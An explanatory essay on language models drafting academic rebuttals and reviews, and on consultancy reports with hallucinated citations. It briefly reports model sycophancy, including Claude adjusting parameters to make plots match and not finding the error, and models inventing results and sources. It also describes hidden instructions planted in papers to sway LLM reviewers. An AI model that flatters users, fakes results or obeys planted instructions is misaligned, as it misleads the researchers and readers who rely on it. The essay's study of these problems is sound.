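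It is unclear how many replies to peer reviewers language models have drafted. Researchers have measured machine text far more in reviews than in authors' replies, which many journals keep private. More is known about the tools for drafting replies, which *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026) traces to a 2023 project by Purkayastha and colleagues. That project generated standard replies based on the attitude behind a reviewer's comment and the kind of response the author wanted. Later tools have moved from generating the whole reply at once towards planning it first.

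One such system is RebuttalAgent, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Paper2Rebuttal*. Suppose a reviewer writes that a paper never explains its choice of data and omits the obvious comparison with a rival method. The program treats these as two concerns. For each one, it searches a compressed version of the paper, retrieves the original wording of relevant passages, and looks for outside literature if the paper is not enough. It then writes a plan. The first concern may need only a pointer to a paragraph in the appendix. The second needs an experiment, so the program lists the experiment as a task for the author and, if it drafts the reply before the experiment is done, leaves a placeholder for the result.

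The placeholder is meant to prevent invented results. Ma and colleagues explain that a model trained on past papers and replies learns to imitate sentences such as "we ran the experiment and accuracy rose", including results from other people's papers.

RebuttalAgent, which plans replies before writing them, was tested on 20 papers from the ICLR conference. Four language models each wrote replies in two ways, directly and through RebuttalAgent, and one of the four, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, graded all the replies from 0 to 5 on nine criteria. The average score was higher with RebuttalAgent for every model, rising from 3.48 to 4.05 for GPT-5 mini and from 3.85 to 4.23 for Gemini 3 Flash. The biggest gains were in how specifically the replies addressed the reviewer. The score for supporting evidence improved least for three of the four models, and with RebuttalAgent it was the lowest of the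 nine scores for all four, at 3.2 to 3.4.

The grades may be unreliable, partly because Gemini 3 Flash was both one of the models tested and the judge. When Ma and colleagues removed the component that checks the plan, the score for covering the reviewer's concerns rose slightly. They attribute this to long, generic answers that touch on everything and score well with an automated grader. No human reviewer received the new replies, so the test does not show whether they would have changed a reviewer's mind.

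In *Defend*, Khatri and Patwardhan (2026) compared machine replies with real authors' replies. They divided 13 reviews of four papers into 185 segments and had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer them in four ways. A language model then judged each answer, using the real reply as a reference. The last column of the table shows whether the model disputed criticisms that the real authors had disputed.

| How the model wrote the reply | Factually correct | Consistent | Refuted when needed |
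|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 45% | 81% | 12% |
| Segment by segment | 58% | 90% | 29% |
| By segment, after diagnosing each criticism itself | 62% | 88% | 29% |
| By segment, with the correct diagnosis supplied | 74% | 94% | 76% |

Diagnosing a criticism here means deciding whether it is faulty, what is wrong with it, and whether to reject it, concede it or promise a change. Gemini did this poorly, with a precision of only 28% when choosing the kind of response. Without guidance, it seldom wrote that a reviewer was wrong.

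The 76% in the bottom row represents an author who guides the program correctly at every step, but in this test the researchers supplied the guidance, using labels based on the real replies. The test is also partly circular, because it tells a model to reject a criticism and then counts whether it did. The improvement in factual correctness, from 62% to 74%, is harder to dismiss and suggests that a model argues more accurately once a person has decided what the argument is. Six researchers who tried the tool rated it 4.25 out of 5 for saving effort and 3.92 for the accuracy of its replies.

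Gemini 2.0 Flash dates from December 2024, and the models in the Shanghai test were mostly fast, inexpensive versions. The best models at the end of 2026 would probably score higher on both tests.

*Dancing in Chains* (2026) describes another program called RebuttalAgent, unrelated to the Shanghai system, that treats a reply as strategic communication. The program estimates the reviewer's state of mind and chooses a strategy of persuasion before it writes. Kong and colleagues report an average improvement of 18.3% over the underlying model. The abstract of *Dancing in Chains* includes a disclaimer that the generated replies are for reference only. A persuasive reply can still be wrong, and a grader that rewards persuasion will not detect the error. Ma and colleagues name misleading but persuasive replies as a risk of their own system.

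Authors often promise changes in their replies that they don't make. Kong and colleagues cite an audit of ICLR 2025 in which authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper while answering reviewers. About a quarter of these, or three per paper, were missing from the final version, and promised experiments were among the most common omissions. The audit covered authors in general, so it doesn't show that language models caused the broken promises. But a language model can easily write "we will add this comparison", which the authors then have to carry out.

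According to Kong and colleagues, the reply-writing systems they surveyed up to mid-2026 generally could not produce new experimental evidence, but other AI systems could. They describe one, ARIS, that ran more than 20 experiments overnight and removed claims from a draft when the results did not support them. A program that combined both kinds of system could answer a request for an experiment by running it, and authors would then need to check the experiment as well as the reply.

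### When the review is also machine-drafted

An author who uses a language model to write a rebuttal may be answering a review that a model also wrote. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model generated over 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026. Many other reviewers use models more lightly. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed reviewers at ICML 2026, another machine learning conference, and the use reported most often was polishing their own text, at 73.8%.

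Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes add criticisms while polishing a review, so a reviewer with two doubts may send six objections. A system like RebuttalAgent, built to answer every concern, will then reply to all six, and the reviewer may have to read a long defence against objections they never had. If the reviewer pastes that defence into a model and asks whether it is satisfactory, author and reviewer may settle the paper's outcome without either having thought about most of the exchange.

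Language models also raise different objections from human reviewers. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5 mini's reviews of 1,441 papers with the human reviews. The model focused more on empirical rigour and technical implementation, and less on the novelty of the design and the clarity of the presentation. It also rated the weaker papers higher than people did. Authors who face such reviews can probably expect more requests about experiments, which reply-writing programs handle worst, and less warning that their idea is old.

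Zhu and colleagues hid instructions in papers for the language model reviewing them. General commands to be positive had a modest effect, but instructions aimed at particular parts of the review substantially changed the ratings and the listed weaknesses. They tested only papers, but the same trick could work in an author's reply, since a reviewer might paste that into a model too.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment at ICML, the conference randomly assigned some papers and reviewers either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help. The acceptance rates were almost equal, at 27.0% and 26.5%, and reviews written under the permissive policy were slightly longer. But that policy did not allow reviewers to use models for drafting or judging, and some reviewers ignored their instructions under both policies. The experiment therefore measured the effect of permission,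 not the difference between machine-drafted and human reviews. It also did not examine authors' replies.

Language models can also improve the exchange between reviewers and authors. Kim and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both describe a randomised trial at ICLR 2025 in which a language model gave reviewers feedback on their drafts. About 27% of those who received it revised their reviews, which became longer and more informative, and reviewers discussed the papers more actively with authors. Kim and colleagues also mention an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a flaw the organisers had planted in a paper, while GPT-4, now an old model, could identify certain flaws. Authors who dismiss a criticism because it sounds machine-written may therefore overlook a real problem in their paper.

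### Writers working in a second language

Most leading journals publish in English, but many people who want to correct a paper in them did not grow up speaking it. A clinician in Japan may notice that a study's dosage table contradicts its text and still need an evening to explain this in acceptable English. A language model can help such writers in place of a native-speaking colleague or a paid editor. Matsubara notes that many authors write a draft and then have a model edit it, which many journals permit to improve readability. He adds that the permitted editing may change 1% of a draft or 80%.

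Leopold accepts that language models help non-native speakers, and some of the newly prolific letter writers in Chaccour and Rudd's data come from countries where English is not the main language. This makes the data harder to interpret, because people who didn't write letters before 2023 because their English was poor would also show a sudden rise in output. But better English doesn't explain 84 letters on 58 topics, since it doesn't supply the expertise to write them.

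The same argument applies to replies. A reviewer may read an awkward sentence as a weak defence, so an author with good data can lose a point through poor phrasing. Many researchers also seem willing to let reviewers use models. For 70.6% of main-track papers at ICML 2026, the authors agreed that reviewers could use a model to understand the paper and polish the review. Some may have agreed because insisting on a ban would also have bound them when they reviewed other people's papers.

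Defend's results suggest that an author in this position can note, in any language, whether each criticism is right and what in the paper answers it, then have the model write the English. The author then has to check the reply against those notes, because a model can alter a fact while improving the prose, as Matsubara found with the misattributed anecdote. This check is hardest for writers with limited English, who need the help most and may not notice that "we found no difference" has become "we demonstrated equivalence".

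## What happens when companies and executives publish machine-drafted reports and replies?

A company's report or an executive's post usually doesn't have to get past someone like a journal editor, who can ask a letter's writer for a quotation from each source. Outsiders find the errors after publication, and they seldom learn how much of the text a language model wrote. Deloitte is an exception, because the Australian government released letters in which the consulting firm explained what its staff had asked the models to do.

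### Deloitte's two government reports

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired Deloitte for A$439,000 to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report on 4 July 2025.

On 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* sent the department a welfare academic's list of doubtful references. Emails the department later released (DEWR, 2025) show that Deloitte had cited two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. Crawford confirmed that neither book existed, though she had written blog posts with similar titles. An article attributed to Carolyn Adams also seemed not to exist, and an article by Terry Carney was cited under the wrong title. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian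 govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) names Christopher Rudge as the person who identified the errors as AI hallucinations.

Eleven days later, Deloitte (2025) explained to Australia's finance department how the errors had arisen. Just before issuing the report, the team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house tool, to shorten a finished summary of a court case and to complete citations in a set style. They had pasted in the summary, their source list and the draft citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

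This account fits the Crawford references fairly well, since a model told to complete a blog post's entry in a legal citation style could easily supply a publisher and page numbers. It fits the Carney reference less well. According to the journalist's email, Deloitte had used the article to justify modular software design, while Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on welfare. Reformatting a citation can garble its title, but it doesn't explain why Deloitte would have cited the article for a claim about software design.

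Deloitte and DEWR also disagreed about disclosure. DEWR had agreed to the use of AI only to analyse the system's code. Deloitte told the finance department that DEWR had been told what caused the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, replied that "at no point" had Deloitte told her department that AI was the cause. She also recorded that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI, and demanded that it return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. Deloitte agreed to repay it.

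On 26 September Deloitte sent a corrected report. Its covering letter lists a new methodology passage on the AI tool that had analysed the code, but none on the tools that had damaged the references. Press reports took the new passage as Deloitte's admission, although it described the use the department had approved. In October Deloitte's chief executive in Australia, Joanne Gorton, apologised and accepted that staff had not followed "appropriate review and oversight processes".

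Deloitte's main finding may well have been right despite the errors. The welfare group ACOSS emphasised in *Remove payment suspensions now after damning Deloitte report* (2025) that Deloitte could not provide assurance that the system works lawfully. Deloitte reached that view by examining the code and the department's policies, and citing a nonexistent law book doesn't change what the code does. The false citation matters more for any claim about what the law requires. Rishniw complained that the errors put the credibility of the whole analysis at risk, which is true even if every recommendation is sound.

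In Canada, Deloitte's references mattered more to its conclusions. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a 526-page health staffing study that cost Newfoundland and Labrador nearly $1.6 million. The *Independent*, a local news outlet, found that Deloitte had cited made-up papers to support its conclusions about cost-effectiveness. One listed the nursing researcher Gail Tomblin Murphy as an author with six others, though she had worked with only three of them.

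Deloitte Canada answered that AI "was not used to write the report" and had only supported a small number of citations, and that the corrections did not affect the findings. Tomblin Murphy suspected heavier use. If the *Independent* was right about the cost-effectiveness analysis, the claim that the findings were unaffected is hard to accept, because an estimate drawn from a nonexistent paper has no evidence behind it. By Deloitte's account, people wrote both reports and used a model for the references and, in the Australian report, for one summary.

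### The EY and KPMG reports

EY and KPMG made no comparable admission. The case against them comes mainly from GPTZero, which sells an AI detector and a tool for finding fabricated citations, so it gains from publicity about either problem. Readers can check most of its findings about references without buying anything.

In late 2025, EY Canada published a 44-page report on fraud in loyalty programmes under the names of two partners and a senior manager. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* reports that almost all the web addresses in the EY report's source list were broken or fake. The executive summary valued all loyalty points at $200 billion and estimated that 30–50% of them go unused, but page 10 gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone, which would make all points worth at least $400 billion. Each version had a fabricated citation, one to *Forbes* and the other to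 McKinsey.

The McKinsey citation had appeared word for word in a blog post on a British financial technology site six months earlier. Whoever wrote EY's report, or a program they used, may have copied it from there. A fabricated citation shows that someone failed to check a source, but a different person may have used the model that invented it.

In a press release quoted in Going Concern's *EY Gets Busted and Yeets Cybersecurity Report Littered With AI Hallucinations*, GPTZero counted 16 hallucinations among the 27 citations in an EY cybersecurity report and called the report 72% AI-generated. EY withdrew the report. In a statement quoted in Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*, the firm said it was reviewing how the report came to be published and mentioned its commitment to responsible AI, but did not say whether a model had written the text.

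KPMG's report, from October 2025, described companies around the world that were supposedly using AI agents to serve their customers. In a second instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, the investigators graded each of its 45 citations twice: once for whether it named a real source accurately, and once for whether the best matching source supported the claim. They could not trace 12 of the citations. Cross-tabulating their grades for the other 33 gives this result:

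| Verdict on the citation | Source supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Unsure (12) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Hallucinated (16) | 6 | 4 | 6 |

Only one citation in KPMG's report was accurate and fully supported its claim. But six of the 16 "hallucinated" citations led to a source that supported KPMG's claim, usually with the source's title paraphrased. Correcting the title, author or date would be enough in those cases. It would not fix the claim about AI agents at the Dutch telecoms company KPN, because the "agents" in the source are human employees. The claim about a Japanese railway's AI travel advice has a similar problem, because its apparent source is a 2019 press release that doesn't mention AI.

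GPTZero's detector rated several of the case studies as likely machine-written. The investigators also argue that a person would not paraphrase title after title in the same way, which is reasonable evidence that a program compiled the references. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report* reports that the *Financial Times* verified the errors and that KPMG removed the report from several of its websites. According to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*, those disputing KPMG's findings included Swiss Federal Railways, UBS, Transport for London and Britain's National Health Service. Their objections confirm that KPMG misdescribed them, but don't show whether a person or a program wrote the descriptions.

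### David Sacks's reply to Dario Amodei

The dispute over David Sacks's post was about the detector. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sacks, an investor who had advised the Trump White House on AI, answered it on X the next day. Within minutes, readers had run his reply through the detector Pangram, which rated it entirely AI-generated. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) reports that Sacks responded by calling such detectors bogus.

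*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) summarises Amodei's essay as a call for the industry to increase AI capability more slowly, without stopping, so that safety work could catch up. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside the leading companies with the same access as employees. AI companies in democratic countries would then coordinate, and eventually there would be a global agreement that included China. Anthropic committed to the first step at once and on its own. In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

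Ronacher had a language model outline Sacks's post so that he could imitate it. In that outline, Sacks tells Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. He argues that the two companies hold a duopoly at the frontier, that by their own account their lead is growing, and that if their unreleased models are frightening, it is up to them to act responsibly. He rejects Amodei's requests in a series of sentences beginning "stop pretending". He adds that slowing down would also benefit the companies commercially, and that it could allow a better debate about regulation than Senator Bernie Sanders's call to shut everything down.

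This answers only part of what Amodei proposed. On the first step, Sacks was telling Amodei to do something he had already begun, since Anthropic was admitting evaluators without waiting for permission. The duopoly argument is relevant to the second step. Amodei worried that commercial competition drives companies to cut corners, and two companies that share the lead and both want to slow down have less to fear from the rest. But Grech counts Elon Musk's company among the three most powerful. Rivals who agree to hold back their products can also face legal trouble under competition law, which is a reason to involve the government. The third step, an agreement with China, is not something private companies can negotiate by themselves. The outline shows that Sacks mentioned China near the end, but not what he argued about it.

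The political scientist David Karpf also distrusts Amodei's motives, but he addresses the mechanism too. In *Okay, But *Who* Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) examines Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors. He argues that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, and that evaluators whom a company invites in have no such power. Karpf and Sacks both point to the companies' self-interest, but Karpf concludes that the industry cannot restrain itself, while Sacks tells it to go ahead without the government.

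A person could easily have written a reply with these gaps, since political posts often answer a convenient version of an opponent's case. Ronacher considers Pangram's false positive rate low, and he later rewrote his imitation of the post by hand to see how the detector would score it. But Sacks may still have supplied every argument and had a model word them, as Matsubara did with his edited letter. Calling detectors bogus is a general objection, and Ronacher doesn't report any explanation from Sacks of how he wrote the post.

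### 1Password's report on AI-written patches

On 6 August 2026, the password-manager company 1Password released *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D.*, a report from a new research unit, Off-by-1 Labs. The report was partly a check on AI companies' claims that their models can repair security holes in software. One critic suspected from the report's errors that AI had done much of the work, but there is no admission or published detector result to confirm this.

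1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the test, in which researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to write patches (code changes that fix a vulnerability) for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities that needed complex fixes. Each model made 20 attempts at each vulnerability for every combination of three environments and nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix. Of the 6,480 resulting patches, the researchers excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix.

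Of the remaining 6,080, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without causing other problems. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the vulnerability in place, introduced a new one, or both. The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%.

In flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, the security writer Davi Ottenheimer attacked 1Password's grading. The two models under test had graded their own patches and each other's, and their grades matched the researchers' review only 65.9% of the time. That is poor, but less damning if the comparison used all five of 1Password's outcome categories, because a model could then be right that a patch failed and still disagree with the researchers about how it failed.

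Ottenheimer's best evidence concerns Copy Fail, a security hole in the Linux kernel. The graders used the maintainers' first fix as their answer key, but that fix contained a small error, which the maintainers corrected in their next change. The models reproduced the error in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders caught it in 24. 1Password had reported that 4.5% of all patches introduced a new vulnerability. Adding the 224 missed cases would raise this to about 8%. If the graders had passed all 224 as clean, correcting those grades would lower the clean-fix rate from 26% to about 22%. Ottenheimer also found in the paper that many patches for a hole in Chrome moved the flaw elsewhere and still passed.

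These corrections make the models look worse than 1Password's headline did, so they hardly show that its pessimism was wrong. His objection that the paper has no human baseline could favour the models. He notes that the first human fix was also defective in both cases that can be checked from the paper, but two cases are far too few to compare models with humans.

Ottenheimer also accuses 1Password of disinformation, because its researchers knew of the grading failures and still led with the uncorrected figures. His complaint about the headline is fair, but his accusation of deceit is weaker, since the researchers described the failures in the paper and released every patch, which is how he found the failures.

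Ottenheimer accepts one result, that wrong guidance ruins the models' performance, and says the fix rate fell from 65.0% to 15.2%. 1Password's post reports 31% with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. The two comparisons may count different things. But Ottenheimer defends the result by arguing that a fifty-point drop can hold up even if the grading is unreliable, and that argument is much weaker for a sixteen-point drop.

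The security company Trail of Bits published its own criticism, "1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading", on 15 September. The company had an interest in the matter. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) announces a partnership with OpenAI to find and fix bugs in open-source software, which produced 64 proposed code changes across 19 projects in its first week. Suha Hussain, a security researcher and former Trail of Bits employee, notes that the company was also the most recent previous employer of all the 1Password authors.

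*FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* (Hussain, 2026) identified errors of a different kind. One diagram lacked the asterisks mentioned in its description. The researchers had rounded 2.8 to "roughly 4". They wrote that there was "very little prior work" and cited 19 sources, mostly company blog posts, but omitted a well-known Meta benchmark on the same subject. They credited only Trail of Bits engineers with work that two other companies had shared. They also described comments from three industry colleagues as "peer review".

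Hussain wrote that some of these errors made her "question the ratio of human to AI assistance", and she called the paper slop. The errors are real faults but weak evidence of AI use. People also forget asterisks, round badly and overlook earlier research, especially when a company wants a paper ready for a launch. Hussain complains of missing citations but not of invented ones, which made the Deloitte and EY cases persuasive. Her main objection is that 1Password adopted the form of scientific research without its standards, and this doesn't depend on her suspicion because a person can do that without AI.

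1Password says in its post that it welcomes criticism of its methods. It acknowledges feedback that the researchers' limits, such as default tool settings and cost caps, may have held the models back, and it suggests testing whether stronger verification would change the results. The post does not address Hussain's list or the point about the answer key.

### How the reports spread, and what the corrections changed

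The trade press reported 1Password's figures the day they were released. SecurityBrief UK, IT Brief UK and eCommerceNews Australia ran the same story with the same quotations. The title of CyberScoop's article, *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken*, was broader than the research, which covered only six vulnerabilities chosen for their difficulty. The reporter gave the success rate as 47%, which is close to the total for all patches that fixed the vulnerability, including those that broke something else. He also got an author's first name wrong. He did warn that the researchers had not tested newer models with stronger security skills.

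Hussain had seen the report in August, discussed it with other researchers and dismissed it. She spoke up in September after learning that it had entered news coverage and companies' security plans. By then the figures had been circulating for six weeks. Security executives and academics then told her they had noticed the same problems but had no forum to raise them or feared a backlash.

A well-known firm's name can also help a weak report reach readers who never see the original. The *Canberra Times* cited EY's loyalty report in an article that more than 60 Australian newspapers reprinted. When GPTZero asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity a question about loyalty fraud, they repeated claims from the report. Trade publications and a major Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report. EY's withdrawal and KPMG's deletions may stop new readers from finding the originals, but they don't change the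 articles based on them.

Sacks did not need a press office to publicize his post, because the conservative site Townhall turned it into a news story the next day, under a headline beginning *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026). No correction is known to have followed the detector's result or his answer to it, and the post contained no false reference that would have forced one. Amodei returned to the subject in a second essay, still asking for laws while Anthropic acted voluntarily. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the essay's proposed principles for legislation, which include embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and has a separate section on voluntary action by Anthropic.

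Deloitte's client, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), got the most from a correction: part of its money back, an apology and a revised report. DEWR published the revised report in October 2025 and described the changes on its web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes". The description left out the rewritten summary of the court case, which Deloitte had listed in its covering letter. On 3 February 2026 DEWR replaced the report again, "to address identified corrections".

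1Password also revised its post. A note under it mentions updates dated 26 October 2026 and adds that Keith Hoodlet, one of the original authors, did not write them. The title now includes the word "complex", which Ottenheimer had criticised the company for leaving out. The 26% figure is still in the first paragraph, and the post still omits how often the graders disagreed with people.

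## Why do machine-drafted rebuttals miss their target?

A language model can write an objection without examining the paper, but how often its objections are wrong has to be measured. The best measurements come from peer review, where experts can compare machine and human criticism of the same manuscript. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers, and the rest came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all from late 2025. Each model could open the manuscript, the supplementary files and any submitted code, and could search the web.

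The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the evidence for it was sufficient. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
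| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models were wrong more often than the best human reviewers, but at least as many of their criticisms met all three standards. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best humans was statistically significant. The machine-written criticisms followed a fixed layout with quotations, so the raters could probably recognize them, and this may have affected the scores.

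These models had the full files, a limit of five criticisms per paper and instructions to quote their evidence. Someone who asks a chatbot for a letter to the editor may provide none of that.

### The prompt asks for objections

A person who types "write a letter disagreeing with this paper" has already decided there is something to disagree with. Kim, Yoon and colleagues asked models for up to five criticisms, so a model could have returned one or none. The machine reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, and none had fewer than two. Manuscripts under review usually do have faults, so this doesn't show that the models invented any. But of the scientists' 260 comments on the models' weaknesses, 46 were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

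A model that looks for faults will often find real ones that hardly matter. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that searched published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong equations. According to Cheng (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, the checker used GPT-5 and found an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Only 30.8% of the papers from NeurIPS, a leading conference, had a mistake that might change how a reader interprets the results. With such a checker, someone could write a rebuttal of almost any paper using only true points.

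Asking for a longer list can make the criticisms worse. Kim, Yoon and colleagues also built an automated version of their test, in which a model replaces the human raters. A reviewing program called OpenAIReview, running on Claude Opus 4.7, produced 18.6 criticisms per paper, and 57.6% met all three standards. Their own program, running on the same model with a limit of five criticisms, had 71.5% meet all three. The two programs differ in other ways, so the limit may not explain the whole gap. When the researchers raised the limit for GPT-5.4 from five to fifteen, it produced 7.4 criticisms on average instead of 3.6 and their quality did not fall, so some models evidently stop when they run out of good objections.

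### The model has not seen everything

If the user pastes in only an abstract, the model does not have the methods section. It can still write that the study did not control for age, because many studies do not.

Models overlook passages even when they have the whole paper. In 37 of their comments, the scientists pointed out that a model had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, faulted a study of future air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, which tend to underestimate fine particles in East Asia. The paper had a calibration procedure for this bias, with an equation and seven lines of explanation. Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute such errors to the amount of material. When the files exceed what a model can hold at once, it replaces them with a summary, which may omit the detail that answers the objection.

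Language models can also misread tables and equations. The AAAI-26 conference gave every main-track submission a machine-written review alongside the human ones. Authors and reviewers who answered a survey preferred the machine reviews on technical accuracy but noted errors in reading some equations and tables, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026).

Many objections also need data that the paper doesn't contain. To show that a few extreme patients produced a trial's result, a critic has to rerun the analysis without them. A model with only the text can raise that possibility but can't test it.

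### Criticisms that fit any paper

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Are we still able to recognize pearls?*, describe reviews that complain of missing ablation studies whether or not the paper needs them. (An ablation study removes one part of a system to see what it contributed.) They think reviewing has become shallower in general and that language models are making the problem worse.

The weakness scientists mentioned most often in their comments, 54 times, was ignorance of what a field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle physics paper from CERN lacked the detail outsiders would need to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who rated this objection agreed that the details were missing but called it irrelevant, because research groups at CERN keep them internally and nobody expects a paper to include them. The model had applied a general rule about openness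 that would be reasonable in some other fields.

If models depend on stock criticisms, different models should tend to make the same ones. Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism of the same paper from another. Two models made the same point in 20.9% of pairs, and two humans in 3.4%. The models' shorter lists explain some of this gap, because they leave fewer pairs that could differ. If two lists of about four criticisms overlapped only as much as human reviews do, roughly 6% of the pairs would match. The remaining gap is large, but it may reflect real faults that both models found as well as shared stock criticisms.

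### Misstated and invented sources

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 nonexistent references. These were especially common in fields that had adopted AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors*, reports another study, which examined 2.5 million papers and found fake references in nearly 3,000 biomedical papers, or about one paper in 850. Both studies covered scientific papers in general, so neither gives a rate for rebuttals. A rebuttal has fewer references than a full paper, but one false reference can remove the whole basis for its argument.

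A model can also misreport a source that exists, as in the letter that cited Carlos Chaccour's own malaria papers against him. Human critics do this as well. *HalluPeer* (2026) sorts false statements in peer reviews into types. Its researchers took software trained to find such statements and ran it on 13,803 human-written reviews from NeurIPS 2024. They inspected 200 of the passages it flagged and found the same types of error. The NeurIPS reviewers could already use ChatGPT, so some of these reviews may have had machine help. When a reviewer quoted an exaggerated claim from a paper to criticise it, the software sometimes wrongly attributed the exaggeration to the reviewer.

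Models invent fewer sources when they have to quote them. The scientists judged the evidence sufficient for 97.1% of GPT-5.2's correct and relevant criticisms and 89.5% of Gemini's.

### Siding with the user

Researchers call a model's habit of agreeing with its user sycophancy. A critic who believes a paper is wrong usually reveals this in the prompt, and a sycophantic model will then generate reasons to agree. The evidence for this cause is less direct than for the others. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini's ratings of papers depended heavily on the reviewing stance in the user's instructions, and Shigeki Matsubara's one-sentence prompts produced letters for and against the same manuscript.

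The physicist Matthew Schwartz writes in Anthropic's *vibe physics* that Claude Opus 4.5 was "eager to please" as he guided it through a theoretical calculation across 110 drafts. According to a summary in the reading notes *llm research*, Claude adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the error. Schwartz wanted a correct result and knew enough to notice the problem, but a critic who wants a paper to be wrong has less reason to check a model's answer when it agrees with them.

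Models do not always argue for their user. In Khatri and Patwardhan's test, Gemini 2.0 Flash was supposed to defend authors, but without guidance it seldom disputed the reviewers' comments. Models may defer to any confident claim in the prompt, whoever made it.

### The sender cannot check, or does not

These errors reach journals when senders don't catch them. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts examined a model's answers to questions about scholarly papers. One answer cited page 13 of a ten-page article, and another cited table 19 of a paper with four tables. The experts rarely noticed false citations, and one did so only because the model got the expert's own name wrong. Once they had a list of error types to look for, five experts found false citations.

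The list helped because these people could recognise an error once they looked for it. A sender from outside the field cannot easily do that, especially when judging whether an objection matters. Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms in the study of *Nature*-family papers. They agreed 85.8% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, but when both correctness and importance were in question, they agreed on importance only 59.9% of the time. If specialists differ this much, an outsider has little chance of telling a serious flaw from a trivial one by reading the model's prose.

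### 872 "major errors" in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer claimed in a widely shared post on X that an audit with Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Greg Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers, examined the claim in *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026). He asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to check some of the reported errors in papers Torrey knew.

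The post said that the audit had indexed about 150,000 papers and audited 50,000. For most of these, the audit only searched for surface problems such as copied text, leftover chatbot phrases, retractions and unfinished notes. That search covered 50,269 papers and found very little. Claude checked only 659 papers in detail, the 200 most cited and 459 added later. All 872 "major errors" came from these, an average of 1.3 per paper. That rate would mean that the typical influential paper in astrophysics contains a major error, which should have made the auditors suspect their definition of one. The rate is easy to miss because 872 looks small next to 50,000.

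The first item on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues on why heavier galaxies contain a larger share of heavy elements. The paper reports that its simulations match observations of how this relation changed over time. Claude objected that the match depends on mixing calibrations, the formulas that convert a galaxy's light into an estimate of its chemical content. Torrey thought "match" was perhaps generous but supported by the evidence, and not an error. He found Claude's corrected version of the claim barely readable. It also gave too much weight to a single calibration, which astronomers generally avoid because individual calibrations are uncertain. GPT-5.2 showed the same weakness with the CERN paper. Torrey had co-written one of the papers that the audit lists as critical of the claim, so he was not defending a result he had always accepted.

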